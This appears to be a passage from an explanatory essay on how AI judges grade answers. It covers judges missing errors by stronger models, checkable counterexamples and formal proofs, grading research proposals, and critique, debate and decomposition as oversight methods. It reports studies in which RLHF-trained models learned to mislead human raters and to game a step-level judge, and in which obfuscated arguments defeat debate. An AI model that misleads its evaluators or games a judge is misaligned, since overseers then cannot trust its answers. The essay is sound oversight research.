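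A model may also answer that a question can't be solved. Without web access, Astra wrongly did this for two of the 50 problems. But on a benchmark with defective questions, that may be the best answer available. A judge should be able to report "the question may be faulty" as a separate verdict, which sends the question and the model's reason to a person.

### How judges cope as models improve

A team without a trustworthy reference answer may ask an AI judge to work out whether an answer is right. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models in this role on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model also answered the problems and graded answers from all 15 models. The models are now old, and the strongest included GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B.

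The judges were worse at catching errors by stronger models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. This comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not come from a separate, harder set. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or stop before reaching an answer, while a strong model is more likely to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

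The 2026 physics audit has similar examples. One question asks for the sum of three symmetry factors, which are numbers used in particle physics calculations. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol did the difficult part correctly, finding the factors 48, 16 and 128, but then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead of the factors themselves. A judge might have taken the agreement between attempts as a sign that the answer was correct.

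A judge that catches 17% of errors is of little use for filtering answers. Suppose the weak model is right 40% of the time and the strong model 80%, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers from either.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before filtering | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that the judge catches | 68% | 17% |
| Correct answers among those accepted | 66% | 82% |

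The judge improves the weak model's output by 26 points and the strong model's by 2. Youden's J, the measure of a judge's usefulness introduced earlier, falls from 0.63 to 0.12.

False rejections depended mostly on how hard the problem was. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study found that 49.0% of correct answers were wrongly rejected on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. These figures seem to be for GPT-4o, whose verdicts the team analysed to find the causes of false rejections, and not for Qwen2.5-72B, so they should not be combined with the 17% as if one judge had made both kinds of error at those rates.

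The judges often solved the problem themselves and rejected answers that differed from their own. On hard problems, another model found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections. The rest must have had some other cause, or a mistake that the checking model missed.

A judge that solves the question itself and compares answers can be less accurate than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own, which is half of them if the wrong answers are evenly split. It correctly grades 0% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones, an average of 25%. Zhou and colleagues found averages below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems and attribute them to this strategy.

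On the same problems, judges were slightly more likely to accept correct answers from stronger models, so better models don't by themselves cause more false rejections. False rejections increase when evaluators move on to harder problems, which they have to do once models solve nearly all the old ones.

A stronger judge helped on problems of medium difficulty, but much less on hard ones. In mathematics, the average of the two success rates levelled off at around 65%. Two models that reason at length before giving a verdict showed the same basic patterns, although they caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones. Today's judges would surely do better on these problems, but evaluators now use them to grade answers to harder ones.

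The 17% figure has two limitations. The study took its labels from benchmark answer keys, so a few of the strong model's "wrong" answers may have been right. The judges also had no references, and Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that judges with references get worse too as the model they grade improves.

### Results that are hard to find but easy to check

A judge can sometimes check an answer it couldn't have produced. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

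In 2026 this happened with the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map must reverse the first. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1, and the map from (x, y) to (x, y − x²) reverses it.

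A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable shows that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. A computer algebra program can check that the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. Neither check depends on whether the judge believed the conjecture or on how the model found the map.

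A judge that has only a reference answer of "no counterexample is known" could mark down a model for finding one. When a program can test an object in the answer, such as a counterexample, the test result should take precedence over the reference.

### Results that a proof checker can confirm

A new theorem usually has no single object to test, so someone has to check its proof. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. People must read the arguments in the remaining roughly 400.

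A proof checker such as Lean can't confirm that the formal statement is the one people meant. This matters more for new results than for a benchmark, whose creators can check one formal statement carefully and use it for every answer. With a new result, the model may have written the statement as well as the proof, so the statement needs grading too.

A person therefore has to read the theorem and the definitions it relies on, though not the proof. It helps to hide the model's explanation at first. A mathematician can translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the translation with the paper's claim. The earlier test for contradictory assumptions is useful here too. The checker also doesn't assess whether a result is important or already known.

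Writing a formal proof takes extra work, and a paper isn't wrong just because it lacks one. It belongs with the undecided answers until someone has read it.

### Proposals with no decisive check

Graders can't verify a research proposal as they would a factorisation, because the evidence doesn't exist until someone does the research. They have to predict how the research will turn out, and their predictions may favour familiar ideas.

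Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real competition for medical research grants. They randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. So did proposals close to an evaluator's own field, perhaps because experts see more faults in work they know well. Because assignment was random, these results can't be explained by harsh evaluators choosing certain proposals. But the researchers couldn't randomize novelty itself, so some of the penalty may reflect weaker proposals.

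Journals show a different pattern. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in the reference lists were. The most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Manuscripts that were also well grounded in conventional combinations did better still. The pattern may differ because reviewers object less to novelty when they can examine results, which a manuscript contains and a proposal does not. This is only a guess, because the two studies also measured novelty differently and covered different fields.

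Even experts may overrate an idea. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas about language models, some written by experts and some by an AI, and reviewers then scored the finished projects. Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, which removed the lead the AI's ideas had held in an earlier comparison of the ideas alone. A judge trained to match reviewers' opinions of proposals would have learned to reward ideas that look better than they are.

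It is better to test a judge against what happened when people tried the ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from papers published after the judge's training data ended and asked the judge which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task, with a tool for finding related papers, was right 77% of the time. OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, even with the same kind of retrieval. On a subset about language processing, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time and human experts 48.9%.

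This makes training against real outcomes look promising, but it doesn't show that the judge is fair to novel ideas. Published papers leave out most ideas that reviewers disliked or that failed. On unpublished ideas, the system's accuracy was 63.6%. An evaluator could divide the test pairs by novelty and check whether the judge underrates the winning idea more often when it is the unusual one.

Mao and colleagues provide indirect evidence that unfamiliar reasoning makes AI judges less accurate without making them harsher. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each step was in the students' faulty working. Even the most likely piece of a student's next step had an average probability of about 0.11, compared with 0.33 in working by AI models. When Gemini 3 Pro made large errors in grading the student answers, it was mostly too lenient. The team sorted these errors into four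 categories, and none fell under "insight recognition". However, school mathematics problems leave little room for new ideas, so this is weak evidence of how a judge would treat an original research plan.

For proposals, a grader can at least score separately whether the idea is new, whether the first experiment is feasible and whether a positive result would matter. A low score on one needn't lower the others. A funder can also set aside some money for proposals on which the graders disagree, or pay for a small first experiment, which gives the next grader some evidence.

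### Critique, debate and decomposition

A judge that can't assess a whole answer may still be able to assess a small claim about it. Critique, debate and decomposition are all meant to replace one hard judgement with several easier ones.

In critique, another model looks for specific faults. For the question about symmetry factors, a critic could write, "The question asks for 48 + 16 + 128. The answer adds their reciprocals." A judge with no knowledge of particle physics can confirm this by reading the question. But Ansari and colleagues describe another problem on which three attempts took a minus sign from a paper about a related but different quantity. A critic could point to that sign, but the judge would need to know much more physics to decide whether it belonged there.

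Critics also report faults that don't exist. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to criticise computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but the models also invented bugs. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. An invented fault is particularly dangerous when an answer is unexpected, because the judge already has a reason to be suspicious. The judge should reject such an answer only for a fault it has confirmed, for example by running the code on the input that supposedly breaks it.

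In debate, two models defend different answers and attack each other's arguments before a weaker judge. When an answer conflicts with the reference, one model can defend the answer and the other the reference. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judges could use verified quotations as well as the debaters' arguments.

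Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics, where the debaters had no such text. Those tasks are closer to the case where a judge lacks skill rather than a document.

Large differences in ability also weaken debate. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated models in several games between a stronger model and a weaker overseer. They estimated that when the stronger model is 400 points ahead on a chess-style scale of general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 10.0% in a game about hidden flaws in code.

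A debater can also win with an argument that nobody can refute in time. Suppose it supports a false claim with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step, so the judge sees no confirmed fault. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces a form of debate in which an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent. The proof requires the argument to be stable in a particular sense, so it doesn't cover every claim.

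Decomposition splits the answer into steps and has the judge check each one. This makes mistakes easier to find, but it can lead the judge to reject long arguments that are valid. If a judge accepts each valid step 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it accepts all 20 steps of a valid argument only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). An unusual argument may need more explanation than a familiar one, which gives the judge more chances to reject it. Checking each doubtful step again with new evidence can prevent many of these rejections.

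All three methods can reward persuasion instead of correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval. The models got better at convincing people but not at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 on programming. Step-by-step grading has the same problem. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model was trained against a judge that graded individual steps. When researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43% of the reward it had gained from training disappeared.

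An evaluator can therefore test a verdict by rewriting both sides of the debate in the same plain style, swapping which model defends which answer, and running the debate again. If the verdict depends on which model debates better or on the original wording, it is no reason to accept or reject the answer. The evaluator can also test these methods on questions with known answers.

### Making an unexpected answer bring its own support

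These results suggest that an unexpected answer should earn credit only if it comes with support the judge can check. Suppose a workshop has 12 hours for cutting and 12 for painting. A toy car takes 2 hours to cut and 1 to paint, and a toy train takes 1 hour to cut and 2 to paint. The reference answer for the most toys the workshop can make is 7, but a model answers 8.

The model supports its answer with a plan for four cars and four trains, which uses exactly 12 hours of each kind of work. It adds that every toy takes 3 hours in total and only 24 hours are available, so no plan can produce more than 8 toys. A judge that could not have solved the problem can check both points and conclude that the reference answer is wrong.

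The support has to suit the claim.

| Claim | Support | What the judge still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A conjecture is false | A counterexample and a program that tests it | That the program tests the stated conjecture |
| A theorem is true | A formal proof | That the formal statement means what the paper claims |
| A calculation gives a different number | A derivation, code and a special case with a known result | That the method applies outside the special case |
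| A source supports another answer | The passage and its context | That the source is reliable |
| A new project will succeed | A small first experiment | That the result will hold on a larger scale |

The person or model that found an answer usually knows best how to support it. The rule also lets the judge check that support instead of solving the problem itself and rejecting any answer that differs from its own. The extra work need not be expensive for a model. Astra's runs on the 50 physics problems cost $2.33 each on average, so an evaluator can afford to ask for a derivation and working code. The experts' time needed to read them may cost far more.

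The main objection is that the rule treats answers unequally. A candidate who writes "beech" gets the mark without proof, while one who writes "elm" has to prove that toymakers use it. If the reference is wrong, candidates must prove the correct answer but not the wrong one in the reference. The rule also favours candidates with the time, money or skill to produce a formal proof, and it would exclude sound proposals that nobody can test yet.

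It is fairer to ask everyone for the same support for their answers before they start, and to check that support for a sample of the expected answers as well as for the unexpected ones. If an exam did not ask for support, the examiner should look for the evidence. Unlike a candidate who has left the exam room, a model can still provide support if asked later, as long as every model being tested gets the same chance.

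A judge should treat an answer that lacks support as undecided, not wrong. If the support fails a check, the judge should count that against the support, and mark the answer wrong only if the failure shows that it is. For example, a flawed proof of a true theorem earns no credit as a proof, but the theorem is still true. How much support to require should depend on how the answer will be used. A plausible but unproved idea may deserve a place on a list for further research, while a fix to medical software needs to pass its tests before anyone installs it.
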